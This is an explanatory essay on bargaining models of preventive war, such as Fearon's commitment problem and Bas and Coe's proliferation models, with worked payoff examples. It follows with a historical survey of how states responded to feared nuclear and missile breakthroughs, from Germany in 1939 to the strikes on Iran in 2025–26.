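A breakthrough is a new capability that would sharply shift the balance of military power towards the state that has it. A government that sees a rival approaching one can attack, join the race or hold back. The Soviet Union, for instance, responded to the Strategic Defense Initiative with research and plans for cheap countermeasures, not with war. Since the 1990s, political scientists have explained such choices with bargaining models, in which war breaks out when two governments cannot reach or keep a deal that both would prefer to fighting.

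### Why a rising state cannot promise restraint

War destroys things that both sides value. If two states each have an even chance of winning, both would do better to split the disputed territory in half and avoid the destruction. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why rational governments sometimes miss such bargains. One reason is that each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has an incentive to bluff. Another is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when each government knows the other's strength and resolve and neither wants to fight.

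A rising state would promise not to use its future strength if that saved it from attack today. But once strong, it would have good reason to break the promise, and no higher authority could stop it. The declining state can foresee this. In Fearon's account, it attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects the rival to attack. In 1914, for example, Russia could not have bound itself to leave the Balkans alone once its army had grown, so there was little point in proposing such a promise.

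### When war now is better than peace later

In Fearon's model, two states dispute something worth 1 a year to whoever holds it, and each values next year's benefits at a fraction $\delta$ of this year's. The rising state would win a war with probability $p_1$ this year and a higher probability $p_2$ from next year on. The winner keeps the whole stake for ever, and fighting costs the declining state $c$.

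If the declining state fights now, it can expect

$$\frac{1-p_1}{1-\delta} - c$$

If it waits, the most the rising state can offer is the entire stake for this year. From next year the rising state will demand as much as it can without provoking a war, so peace will then be worth no more to the declining state than a war fought from its weaker position. The best peace available is therefore worth

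$$1 + \delta\left[\frac{1-p_2}{1-\delta} - c\right]$$

War now is worth more than this whenever

$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c(1-\delta)^2$$

Suppose that $\delta$ is 0.9, so that the stake is worth 10 in all. The declining state has a 50 per cent chance of winning now and a 20 per cent chance next year, and fighting would lower its payoff by 1. Fighting now is worth 5 − 1 = 4. Fighting next year would be worth only 2 − 1 = 1, so peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, and the declining state attacks. Because fighting lowers its payoff so little, it would attack even if its chance of winning were going to fall only from 50 to 43 per cent.

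Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found a more general condition. Let $M_r$ and $M_d$ be what the rising and the declining state can each secure by fighting, and $B$ the value of everything in dispute. Bargaining breaks down if

$$\delta M_r(\text{next year}) - M_r(\text{now}) > B - [M_r(\text{now}) + M_d(\text{now})]$$

The left side measures how fast the rising state is gaining power, and the right side how much the two states would lose in total by fighting. If each state loses 1 by fighting, the left side in the example is 0.9 × 7 − 4 = 2.3 and the right side is 10 − 8 = 2, so war follows. The margin is narrower than in Fearon's version because Powell lets the rising state hand over everything it could credibly promise, which would raise the value of peace to 3.7, still less than the 4 from war.

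The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. If the declining state's chance of winning fell from 50 to 20 per cent in equal steps over five years, it would accept peace even on Fearon's assumptions, provided the rising state gave it 94 per cent of the stake in the first year and slightly less in each of the next four. If the same fall took four years, no offer would be enough. A rising state can therefore keep the peace through concessions when power shifts slowly, but a sudden shift leaves it too little time to concede enough.

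Powell showed that the same mechanism can produce a pre-emptive attack. A state that does not attack gives its rival the chance to strike first, and if striking first brings a large advantage, power shifts suddenly to the rival. Vulnerable missiles and partial defences make that shift larger.

He also described a different motive for war. A government might prefer fighting one war to bearing the cost of arming forever to deter a rival. President Eisenhower raised this possibility in a 1953 letter to his secretary of state.

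### What secure retaliation changes

Nuclear retaliation raises the cost of war far above 1. If war costs the declining state 6, fighting now is worth 5 − 6 = −1. Fighting later would be worth −4, so the state could not credibly threaten it and might have to concede everything to its rival. But conceding everything is worth 0, which is still better than fighting now. Fearon's short condition gives the wrong answer here because it assumes the rising state demands 140 per cent of the stake. In this example, the declining state stops preferring war once the cost reaches 4.

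The model probably exaggerates how much a nuclear-armed state would have to concede. A war would also devastate the rising state, so it would be foolish for that state to push an opponent that might resist. If both states could still retaliate after a nuclear attack, shifts in other kinds of military power therefore matter much less, as Jervis and Waltz argued.

The value of 0 assumes that a state which gives way loses only the stake. If a rival's breakthrough entirely removed the state's ability to retaliate, for example by revealing the position of every submarine, the state might also lose its independence or much of its population. If that loss outweighs everything else, its government has to compare the chance of destruction if it attacks now with the chance if it waits.

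Even then, a full-scale attack rarely makes sense. If the rival's present forces would almost certainly destroy the attacker, a 20 per cent risk of destruction later is no reason to start a war today. The greater danger is a limited strike that a government expects to stop the breakthrough with only a small risk of nuclear retaliation, say 5 per cent. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to a race for superintelligent AI.

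### Attacking a programme that may not exist

In Fearon's model, the rising state grows stronger whatever it does, as a country with a fast-growing economy might. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that most large and rapid shifts in power come instead from military investments that a government chooses to make. Because these investments are a choice, a rival can deter them. In the paper's model, if both sides can see every investment, the threat of preventive war stops the weaker state from starting a programme, and there is no war.

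Secrecy undermines this peace. A state that thinks it can hide a weapons programme may be tempted to finish the weapon before its rival can respond. Knowing this, the rival may attack without conclusive proof that the programme exists. It cannot adopt a simple rule, because secret programmes would be safe if it promised never to attack without proof, and if it always attacked, no state would start a programme and there would be nothing to attack.

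A rough calculation shows how often such attacks could be mistaken. Suppose an attack would certainly work and would harm the attacking government a tenth as much as the rival's breakthrough would. Attacking is then worthwhile whenever the government thinks the chance that the rival has a secret programme is above 10 per cent. A rival that built secret weapons more often than that would invite attack, and one that built them less often could safely build more, so the level of suspicion tends to settle near 10 per cent. At that level, nine attacks in ten would hit a state with no programme. If an attack did half as much harm as the breakthrough, only half would be mistakes. Strikes that are more effective and less harmful to the attacker could therefore lead to more attacks on innocent states.

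### Not knowing when the weapon will arrive

Even a government that knows about a rival's programme can rarely tell when it will succeed. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, modelled a state that already has a new weapon and watches a rival that has some chance each year of getting it. In the model, war is more likely if the rival's success is likely and would cause a large, lasting shift in power. War is never worthwhile if the shift would be smaller than the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

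Suppose the weapon's owner would win a war with probability 0.9 while only it has the weapon, and 0.5 once both sides do. War costs each side a tenth of the stake every year, and $\delta$ is again 0.9. In Bas and Coe's model, the owner should attack only if the rival's chance of getting the weapon in the coming year is above about 11 per cent. Below that, it does better to exploit its advantage for another year and put off the cost of fighting.

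Waiting is risky because the rival may succeed in the meantime. A programme with a 5 per cent chance of success each year has a 23 per cent chance of succeeding within five years, even though its annual chance never reaches the level that would provoke an attack. The rival also has good reason to hide its progress. If the owner could see everything, it would know when success was imminent and would have the strongest incentive to attack just before. With little information, it has to spread the probability of success over many years, and no single year may look dangerous enough to justify an attack.

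This seems to contradict Debs and Monteiro, who argue that visibility brings peace, but the two accounts differ on whether the threat of attack can stop the rival from starting. If it can, visibility helps keep the peace because the rival knows it would be caught. In Bas and Coe's model, the rival goes ahead anyway, so visibility mainly helps its enemy choose when to strike.

*A Model of Arms Proliferation and Prevention*, a chapter Coe wrote with Bas, divides a nuclear programme into two stages, such as enriching uranium and then building a warhead. The observing state occasionally learns which stage its rival has reached, but in other years it learns nothing. If stopping a second-stage programme would be worth a war, the observing state attacks when it learns that its rival has reached that stage, or when it has gone long enough without learning anything.

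How strongly an observer suspects a rival that has not tested a weapon depends on which stage of the programme is harder. If the rival has a 30 per cent chance each year of completing the first stage and a 10 per cent chance of completing the second, then after five years without news there is a 77 per cent chance that it has reached the second stage. An attack at that point would have a nearly one in four chance of being premature. But if the second stage is easy, with a 50 per cent chance of success each year, the probability that the rival has reached it never rises above 43 per cent, because a rival that had done so would probably have tested a weapon by now. New intelligence that the programme is still in its first stage can end a crisis just before an attack.

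The two theories therefore predict different mistakes. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a government may attack a country that has no programme, while in Bas and Coe's it may attack a programme that is much less advanced than it believes.

Bas and Coe (2016) conclude in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* that policies that delay nuclear programmes or improve monitoring, such as sabotage or better spying, may encourage the spread of nuclear weapons instead of preventing it. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* adds that missile defence might backfire in the same way.

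With the numbers above, a delay could do so. If a rival has a 15 per cent chance of success each year, the owner of the weapon attacks. If sabotage cuts the chance to 8 per cent, the owner tolerates the programme, which then has a 57 per cent chance of succeeding within ten years. That may still be better than a war.

### Choosing a response

A government that fears a breakthrough has several options between war and doing nothing.

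| Response | Most attractive when | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive attack | The shift would be large, sudden and lasting, and a strike would probably stop it | Retaliation, or an attack on mistaken intelligence |
| Sabotage | The programme depends on a few machines, sites or people within reach | It usually buys time, not a lasting halt |
| Racing | The state could reach the breakthrough almost as soon as its rival | It gives the rival the same fear |
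| Hedging with more diverse forces | There is time to build them, and the breakthrough would defeat only some kinds | It is expensive and may look like a build-up |
| Negotiation | Each side can check what the other is doing | A rival may use the talks to gain time |

A strike's chance of success and how long its effect lasts can determine whether it is worthwhile, even when the feared shift is large. Suppose a state holds half of a stake worth 10 and expects a breakthrough to take away all 5 of its share. A limited strike would bring a loss of 1 and a 10 per cent risk of setting off a war that brings a loss of 6, so the expected loss is 1.6. The strike is worthwhile only if it has at least a 32 per cent chance of stopping the programme for good. If it could delay the breakthrough by only two years, the state would gain about 0.95, so the strike would not be worthwhile even if it were certain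 to succeed. Bas and Coe (2012) similarly observed that limited attacks may bring smaller losses than a full war but might have to be repeated.

For the same reason, governments often prefer to race or hedge. Racing works best against a lead that the rival cannot keep for long. Bas and Coe argue that building more of the old weapons is usually a poor answer to a major breakthrough, because it cannot offset a shift large enough to cause a war. More diverse forces, however, reduce the shift itself. A breakthrough in finding submarines would matter much less to a country that could still retaliate with mobile missiles and bombers. But this kind of hedge can take a decade or more to build, so it is useless against a breakthrough that arrives without warning.

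In Fearon's model, the rising state also has a reason to limit its growth or hand over some of the sources of its strength, because this may prevent an attack. European powers sometimes did something similar when they let a rival take territory in compensation for their own gains. A declining state could also remove its reason to attack by committing to fight later if the rival demanded too much, but neither state's promise would do much to prevent war unless something enforced it.

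Talk alone rarely solves the problem because, as Bas and Coe point out, a state would always describe its programme as slow, whatever the truth, so its rival would ignore the claim. Inspections can be convincing, but they benefit only a state whose progress is slow, because a state close to success would be showing its rival a reason to attack now. In *Give Peace a (Second) Chance* (2018), Bas and Coe found that deals to stop a nuclear programme are most likely when it is rudimentary or seems close to success, but not in between. A late deal has to offer more, but a state that breaks it faces immediate conflict instead of sanctions. A state that expects a generous late offer will refuse an early one. In their theory, a deal is possible only if there would otherwise be a damaging conflict.

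Negotiation also becomes harder when nobody can identify the breakthrough in advance, but this uncertainty makes war less likely. Bas and Coe (2012) showed that two states might fight before either has a new weapon if both know what is coming and expect it to favour one side. If they do not know what the next technology will be, they should expect its effect to be modest, because most new technologies have modest effects.

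### How well the theory fits real governments

In these models, governments estimate power correctly, or at least update their estimates sensibly, and act as a single person would, but critics doubt all of these assumptions. The American reaction to the Tallinn sites shows how badly a capable intelligence service can misjudge a rival's technology, and an exaggerated breakthrough can provoke a war as easily as a real one. The possibility of misjudgement can also keep the peace. In the model in *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states don't know future shifts in power and estimate them from past and present capabilities. The commitment problem still causes wars in this model, but fewer than in the standard ones, because states keep revising their estimates and allow for being wrong.

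Domestic politics is a more serious difficulty, because it can make war attractive to leaders even when it is bad for their country. Powell showed one way this could happen. Suppose the governing party keeps nine-tenths of whatever the country gains, and its opponents would do the same if they took power. The country has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of the stake. The government has a 50 per cent chance of staying in power if it settles peacefully, but an 80 per cent chance if it wins a war. Fighting is then worth 0.53 of the stake to the government on average. A settlement that gave the country the entire stake would be worth only 0.50, so no foreign concession could persuade the government to settle. The problem again arises because nobody can enforce a promise, in this case the opposition's promise to share power or wealth, but it can arise even if the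 balance between the two countries does not change.

Moral restraint works in the opposite direction. *Historical Trends on Preemption* explains that a balance-of-power system may call for preventive war against a state that is growing too strong, whereas a collective security system condemns whoever strikes first. Bas and Coe (2012) report that Quester and Silverstone used American moral objections to explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before the Soviets had the bomb. Bas and Coe thought that American leaders might instead have expected to have more time, but admitted that their model could not show which explanation was right. Supporters of the theory can always treat a moral objection as an extra cost of war, but this makes the theory harder to refute, because they can explain any case of restraint by raising the cost afterwards.

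Fearon's theory is better at identifying dangerous conditions than at predicting particular wars. Erik Gartzke went further in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999). He argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why one crisis ended in war and another did not is much like explaining a coin toss.

Some predictions can still be checked. If Bas and Coe are right, attacks and crises should follow intelligence about a programme's progress rather than occur at random. Their 2016 study found that progress and estimates of it explain most of the dealings between states seeking nuclear weapons and their potential attackers. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* covers more than ten military strikes on nuclear programmes, many of them against targets that were officially peaceful and under international inspection. These strikes fit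 the prediction that governments will attack on ambiguous evidence. They do not prove that the attackers were wrong, because a civilian reactor or enrichment plant can also help a country build a bomb.

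## What states did when they feared a rival's breakthrough

The strikes that Fuhrmann collected are only part of the historical record. When the feared rival was another great power, governments since 1939 have nearly always responded by building weapons of their own, even when some of their generals wanted to attack. Archives, satellite pictures and inspections have since shown what many of these rivals were really doing.

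### Germany's atomic bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that uranium might be used to build extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling ore from the Czech mines it controlled. Fear of a German bomb was reasonable because two Berlin chemists had discovered nuclear fission only months earlier, Germany still had first-rate physicists, and Allied intelligence could learn little about their work. The United States and Britain decided to try to build a bomb first, and the Manhattan Project eventually cost about $2 billion.

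States also attacked their rivals' programmes. German scientists wanted heavy water, which slows neutrons in a reactor, and their main source was a plant in occupied Norway. Fuhrmann describes a failed British commando raid in 1942, a bombing raid in November 1943 that set production back by a few months, and the sinking in 1944 of a ferry carrying heavy water to Germany.

Germany was never close to a bomb. By 1942 its army had concluded that nobody could build one in time to affect the war, and the small research programme that continued never produced a working reactor. An American intelligence mission discovered this from papers it captured in Strasbourg in November 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb, soon left. Almost everyone else stayed, and in August 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan.

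### The Soviet bomb and talk of preventive war

The United States underestimated its rival in the case of the first Soviet atomic bomb. In July 1949 American intelligence agencies thought the bomb would most probably be ready in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested it on 29 August, with the help of spies who had supplied the American design.

Some Americans had already been thinking about attacking first. The military historian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread after 1945, though leaders were often cryptic about it because it offended the American ideal of never striking first. Marc Trachtenberg, in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), found that many government officials took the idea seriously between 1949 and 1954. His title refers to the American nuclear lead, which would lose its value as the Soviet stockpile grew. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews,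 said publicly that the country should be willing to start a war to "compel cooperation for peace", and the State Department disowned his speech. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested that the United States consider deliberately starting a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious menace. President Eisenhower, who had raised the question a year earlier, ruled out preventive war in a policy paper that winter.

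The military case for a preventive attack on the Soviet Union was weak. In May 1949, according to the historian David Holloway, a committee of the Joint Chiefs reported that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the country. The Soviet army could have answered such an attack by invading Western Europe, so the United States had reason to hold back even before Moscow had any bombs. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues that no American president facing a real prospect of nuclear war has believed he could safely dominate the escalation. But American war plans of the 1950s relied on a huge first blow.

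### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test also revived an American proposal for the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 the General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists under Oppenheimer that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, unanimously opposed a crash programme to build one. Six of the eight members present thought the United States should never build the weapon. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted it to invite other countries to join it in a pledge not to build one, since a test that broke the pledge would be detectable.

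The six also thought that if only the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb, the United States could still do comparable damage in retaliation with its large stock of atomic bombs. The Joint Chiefs and some scientists, including Edward Teller, replied that a Soviet monopoly would be intolerable. On 31 January 1950 President Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build the bomb. They said yes, and he approved the programme in a meeting that lasted about seven minutes.

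Soviet physicists had been studying hydrogen weapons since the late 1940s. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have treated American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. The committee was probably wrong, then, to hope that restraint would spread, but its argument about retaliation was sound. The United States tested a ten-megaton device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb of comparable design three years later, in November 1955. Even if the United States had come second by a few years, it could have destroyed many Soviet cities with the weapons it already had.

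### Bombers, missiles and the "window of vulnerability"

In the mid-1950s American analysts feared a "bomber gap". At an air show in 1955 the Soviet air force apparently flew the same few heavy bombers past the stands more than once. By 1956 some analysts were forecasting that it would have as many as 800 heavy bombers by about 1960, but it had fewer than 200.

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, American fears shifted to intercontinental missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the United States was falling behind.

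| Date of American estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | 500 by 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 in place |
| *Actual number in September 1961* | *about 4* |

The 1958 estimate described what Soviet factories could produce if Moscow made the effort, not what anyone had seen them producing. Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting about mass production. But his first intercontinental missile was huge, slow to fuel and very expensive to base, so he bought only a handful and waited for a better one. American satellites, which began returning pictures in August 1960, showed that he was bluffing. By late 1961 the United States had several dozen intercontinental missiles and about 80 missiles on submarines.

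The correction did not stop the build-up. Kennedy's government sped up its missile programmes and went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The exaggerated American fear of a missile gap had helped to create a real gap in America's favour, which Khrushchev had good reason to fear. That gap was one of his reasons for sending shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962.

After overestimating Soviet deployments, American analysts began to underestimate them. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), Albert Wohlstetter compared the Pentagon's forecasts from the 1960s with what the Soviet Union later deployed, and found that the forecasts were nearly always too low. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

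This growth, together with multiple warheads and better guidance, led to the "window of vulnerability" debate of the 1970s. In 1976 an outside panel known as Team B accused the CIA of underestimating Soviet ambitions. President Carter proposed shuttling 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters so that Soviet planners would not know which to attack. President Reagan dropped that plan, and the United States eventually put 50 MX missiles in ordinary silos, which did not make them safer. The country also built the accurate Trident II submarine missile.

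Bunn and Tsipis doubted the "window of vulnerability" at the time because the outcome of any attack was so uncertain. Podvig later examined Soviet records and concluded in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) that Soviet missiles of the period were much less accurate than American intelligence had believed, and that the Soviet programme had not aimed at a first strike. Soviet accuracy did improve during the 1980s, so the fear was wrong more about the timing than the trend. Even so, American submarines at sea would have survived a first strike.

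### Plans to attack China's programme

The United States came closer to attacking China, a much weaker rival. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the discussions of an attack from declassified papers. An adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test would probably be the worst event of the 1960s. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the CIA that the president thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable". Nobody had yet thoroughly studied how a nuclear-armed China would behave.

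In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed ways to put pressure on Beijing. They included

- sabotage or invasion by the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan;
- a naval blockade;
- conventional air attacks on nuclear facilities;
- a tactical nuclear weapon against a selected target.

General Curtis LeMay, acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called overt force unrealistic and warned of escalation if the United States acted alone. With Soviet approval, China might instead acquiesce quickly. That July an American envoy, Averell Harriman, raised the subject with Khrushchev, who was not interested and said that having the bomb would make China more restrained. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid with American transport. Kennedy doubted that aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men so far inland without being shot down, and he did not want to repeat the failed Bay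 of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. A conventional bombing plan completed in December needed so many flights that the Joint Chiefs proposed studying a nuclear attack instead.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, produced the most careful analysis. He argued in 1963 that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could strike China but China could not strike the United States. He expected Beijing to remain cautious and to use the bomb mainly to deter attacks on its own territory. The National Security Archive quotes the State Department's view that the bomb had "direct military value" to China as a deterrent.

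In April 1964 Johnson examined the options for an attack. Destroying the facilities would weaken the case for an Indian or Japanese bomb, but he estimated that it would delay China's programme by only four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and the United States might not know about every target. On the illustrative figures in the previous section, a strike that caused a five-year delay would be justified only if it had at least a 78 per cent chance of working. George Rathjens, an arms control official, thought Johnson had understated the danger. He pointed out that losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than a similar attack would hurt China.

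President Johnson and his advisers decided on 15 September 1964 to let China test its bomb rather than make an unprovoked attack alone. China tested it on 16 October. Three weeks before the decision, CIA analysts had predicted that the test would not take place until after the end of the year. They assumed that the bomb would use plutonium and believed that China's only suitable reactor, at Baotou, could not have produced enough by then. But fallout from the test showed that the bomb contained enriched uranium. The uranium came from a plant at Lanzhou that had begun producing weapon-grade material in January, when American officials still thought the plant was unfinished.

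A raid on Baotou alone would therefore have missed the source of the bomb. Bombing Lanzhou as well might have delayed the programme, but choosing that target would have been partly luck. Burr and Richelson judge that an attack would undoubtedly have done far more harm than good, since China's bomb was not followed by an onslaught on its neighbours. They are probably right, although one of the benefits Johnson saw in an attack was real, since India tested a nuclear device ten years after China did, partly in response.

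### Soviet threats in 1969

By 1969 the Soviet Union was more worried about China than the United States was. On 2 March Chinese troops ambushed and killed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed river island, and larger clashes followed. Gerson (2010) argues in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* that Mao meant the ambush to deter Soviet aggression, but Soviet leaders saw it as aggression. Over the following months, the Soviet Union offered talks while hinting that it might destroy China's nuclear facilities.

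At first China dismissed the threats. On 27 August the director of the CIA told reporters that Moscow had been asking foreign governments how they would react to a strike. The Chinese leadership then took the danger seriously and, a few weeks later, agreed to negotiate. But it began to fear that the talks were cover for a surprise nuclear attack. Mao and other leaders left Beijing in mid-October, and on 18 October China put its few nuclear weapons on full alert, the only time it has done so.

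Historians are unsure whether Moscow was ready to carry out the threat. According to the National Security Archive (2001), some American officials at the time thought an attack was possible. Fuhrmann counts it as a strike the Soviet Union seriously considered, while Burr and Richelson leave Moscow's intent open. China had already had nuclear weapons for five years, so a state's first few bombs do not necessarily make it safe right away. Gerson suggests that China relied less on its small arsenal than on its huge army and the prospect of a long conventional war. The threats brought China into negotiations, but they also raised the risk of an accidental nuclear launch.

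### Iraq from Osirak to 2003

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iranian aircraft had attacked the reactor the previous September but did little damage. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that without the Israeli raid, Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and used them to destroy Israel.

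The Osiraq reactor was less dangerous than Begin claimed. International inspectors monitored it, and France had promised to shut it down if France detected military use, according to an article from the University of Southern California's Dornsife College. Reiter adds in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. Iraq wanted to build a bomb but had not organised a programme to do so.

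The attack on Osirak seems to have triggered a secret Iraqi weapons programme that had not existed before. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* bases this finding on new Iraqi sources. Carpenter and Grufman's summary of the article notes that the raid also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route, and that secrecy caused further delay. Ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was close to having a bomb.

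A defender of the raid can reply that Iraq might have started such a programme anyway and would then have had a reactor to help it. This is possible, but the raid destroyed a facility that outsiders were watching, and Iraq then continued its work out of their sight. The argument that the delay saved the region also depends on Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990, which nobody in 1981 could have predicted. Iraq invaded before it had a bomb, and the war that followed exposed the programme.

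During that war the United States bombed many Iraqi nuclear sites. Many bombs missed, and some facilities escaped because American planners did not know where they were or that they existed. Inspectors learned only after the war how large the programme had been. One of Iraq's methods for enriching uranium used large electromagnets, a technique so old-fashioned that Western analysts had paid it little attention.

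This surprise affected later judgements. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and could make a weapon between 2007 and 2009, or within a year if it bought the nuclear material abroad. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived programme. The United States invaded thirteen days later. Its own investigators then established that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991 and had made no organised effort to restart it.

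Debs and Monteiro use the 2003 Iraq war to illustrate their argument that a government may attack without proof when it fears a hidden programme. Analysts in 2002 had some reason to distrust an absence of evidence, because Iraq had deceived inspectors before. But by March 2003 inspectors had been back for more than three months, and their findings should have made a hidden programme seem less likely.

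### Syria in 2007

In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor at al Kibar that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help. President George W. Bush had declined to order a US strike. Fuhrmann quotes his view that bombing a country without warning or public justification would cause "severe blowback", though he thought the mission would be easy. Few governments protested the Israeli strike. Syria bulldozed the ruins, but the IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor. Syria is not known to have tried again, and its civil war soon made another attempt very difficult.

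### The strikes on Iran

Iran's nuclear programme was far larger than Iraq's in 1981 or Syria's. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent typical of weapons. The IAEA calculates that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. Western governments and the IAEA believe that Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, while Iran says its work has always been peaceful. In March 2025 the US director of national intelligence testified that Iran was not building a weapon. Israel's government said that waiting had become too dangerous.

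Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June with strikes on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an introduction to a scholarly roundtable, reports that the United States has acknowledged using cyber operations in the attack. Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. They did heavy damage, but they also ended most of the inspections that could have measured it.

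Before the attack, inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and later allowed inspectors into some undamaged sites but not the bombed ones. European governments brought back UN sanctions in September 2025, and Iran responded by abandoning an agreement to restore inspections, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. The day before the first strikes, Iran had told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The bombing prevented a visit planned for 13 June, and inspectors have never seen the plant. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* that diplomats suspect it is in tunnels.

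By February 2026 the IAEA could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). A third round of American-Iranian talks ended without a deal on 26 February, and two days later the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Trump has long said the purpose was to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon. In Bas and Coe's theory, an observer may attack when it has gone too long without news of a rival's programme. The war fits this prediction, although these governments also had other disputes.

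The heaviest fighting wound down in April. In June American aircraft struck again, and Iran fired at Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan, according to AP's *US launches new strikes on Iran* (2026). The United States and Iran signed a memorandum that month to stop the fighting. The United States resumed large-scale strikes on 8 July, accusing Iran of breaking the terms on the Strait of Hormuz, according to *US waiting for Iran's next move on ending war* by the Russian state agency TASS. The United States has since relied mainly on a blockade of Iranian ports. On 4 December Iran's top security official said that the strait would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions, and Trump said that new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had a new government (CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*).

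In its report of 13 November, the IAEA still could not locate either the 440.9 kilograms or about 8,600 kilograms of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency also could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of this material. Iran has not tested a weapon. The attacks have probably delayed its ability to enrich uranium on a large scale, but they have made it harder for outsiders to tell whether it is secretly making a bomb.

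### Comparing the cases

| Case | Fear | Later evidence | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1939–45 | An atomic bomb | A small programme without a working reactor | Racing, with raids on a plant in Norway |
| Soviet Union, 1949–54 | A growing atomic arsenal | The first test came almost four years early | Building; preventive war rejected |
| Soviet Union, 1950 | A hydrogen bomb | A real programme, about three years behind | Building |
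| Soviet Union, 1955–61 | More bombers and missiles than the United States | Far fewer than forecast | Building |
| Soviet Union, 1970s | A disarming strike on American silos | Missiles less accurate than believed | Building |
| China, 1961–64 | An atomic bomb | A test in 1964, then caution | Strikes studied and rejected |
| China, 1969 | A hostile nuclear neighbour | A very small arsenal | Soviet threats, then talks |
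| Iraq, 1981 | Plutonium for bombs | No organised weapons programme | Israeli air strike |
| Iraq, 2003 | A revived programme | None since 1991 | Invasion |
| Syria, 2007 | A secret reactor | Very likely correct | Israeli air strike |
| Iran, 2025–26 | A bomb within reach | Material for several bombs; no known weapon | Strikes, war and blockade |

Governments exaggerated three of the table's five fears about great powers, and they responded to all five mainly by building weapons. The worst error in the table concerned Iraq in 2003, however, so exaggeration was not limited to fears about great powers. The responses differed more clearly, since states attacked nuclear programmes almost exclusively in countries without nuclear weapons, while a nuclear-armed China faced only threats.

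An exception occurred in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor, although Israel was generally believed to have nuclear weapons. The missiles missed by a wide margin. States without nuclear weapons were not always attacked. India considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta several times in the 1980s but held back, partly for fear of international condemnation. In 1994 the United States was prepared to risk war over North Korea's nuclear programme but made a deal instead. The deal later collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea could both have done great harm with conventional weapons. Iran could too, as its attacks on Gulf states and shipping have shown, but it was attacked anyway.

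Factors other than fear of retaliation may also explain why states attacked some nuclear programmes and not others. Fuhrmann finds that attacks are more likely when the two countries have fought before and the target is a dictatorship. Israel left Algeria's nuclear facilities alone, for instance, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. The Iraqi and Syrian programmes each depended on one main site, which made them easier to attack. Weakness, hostility and a vulnerable programme often occurred together, and there are too few cases to separate their effects.

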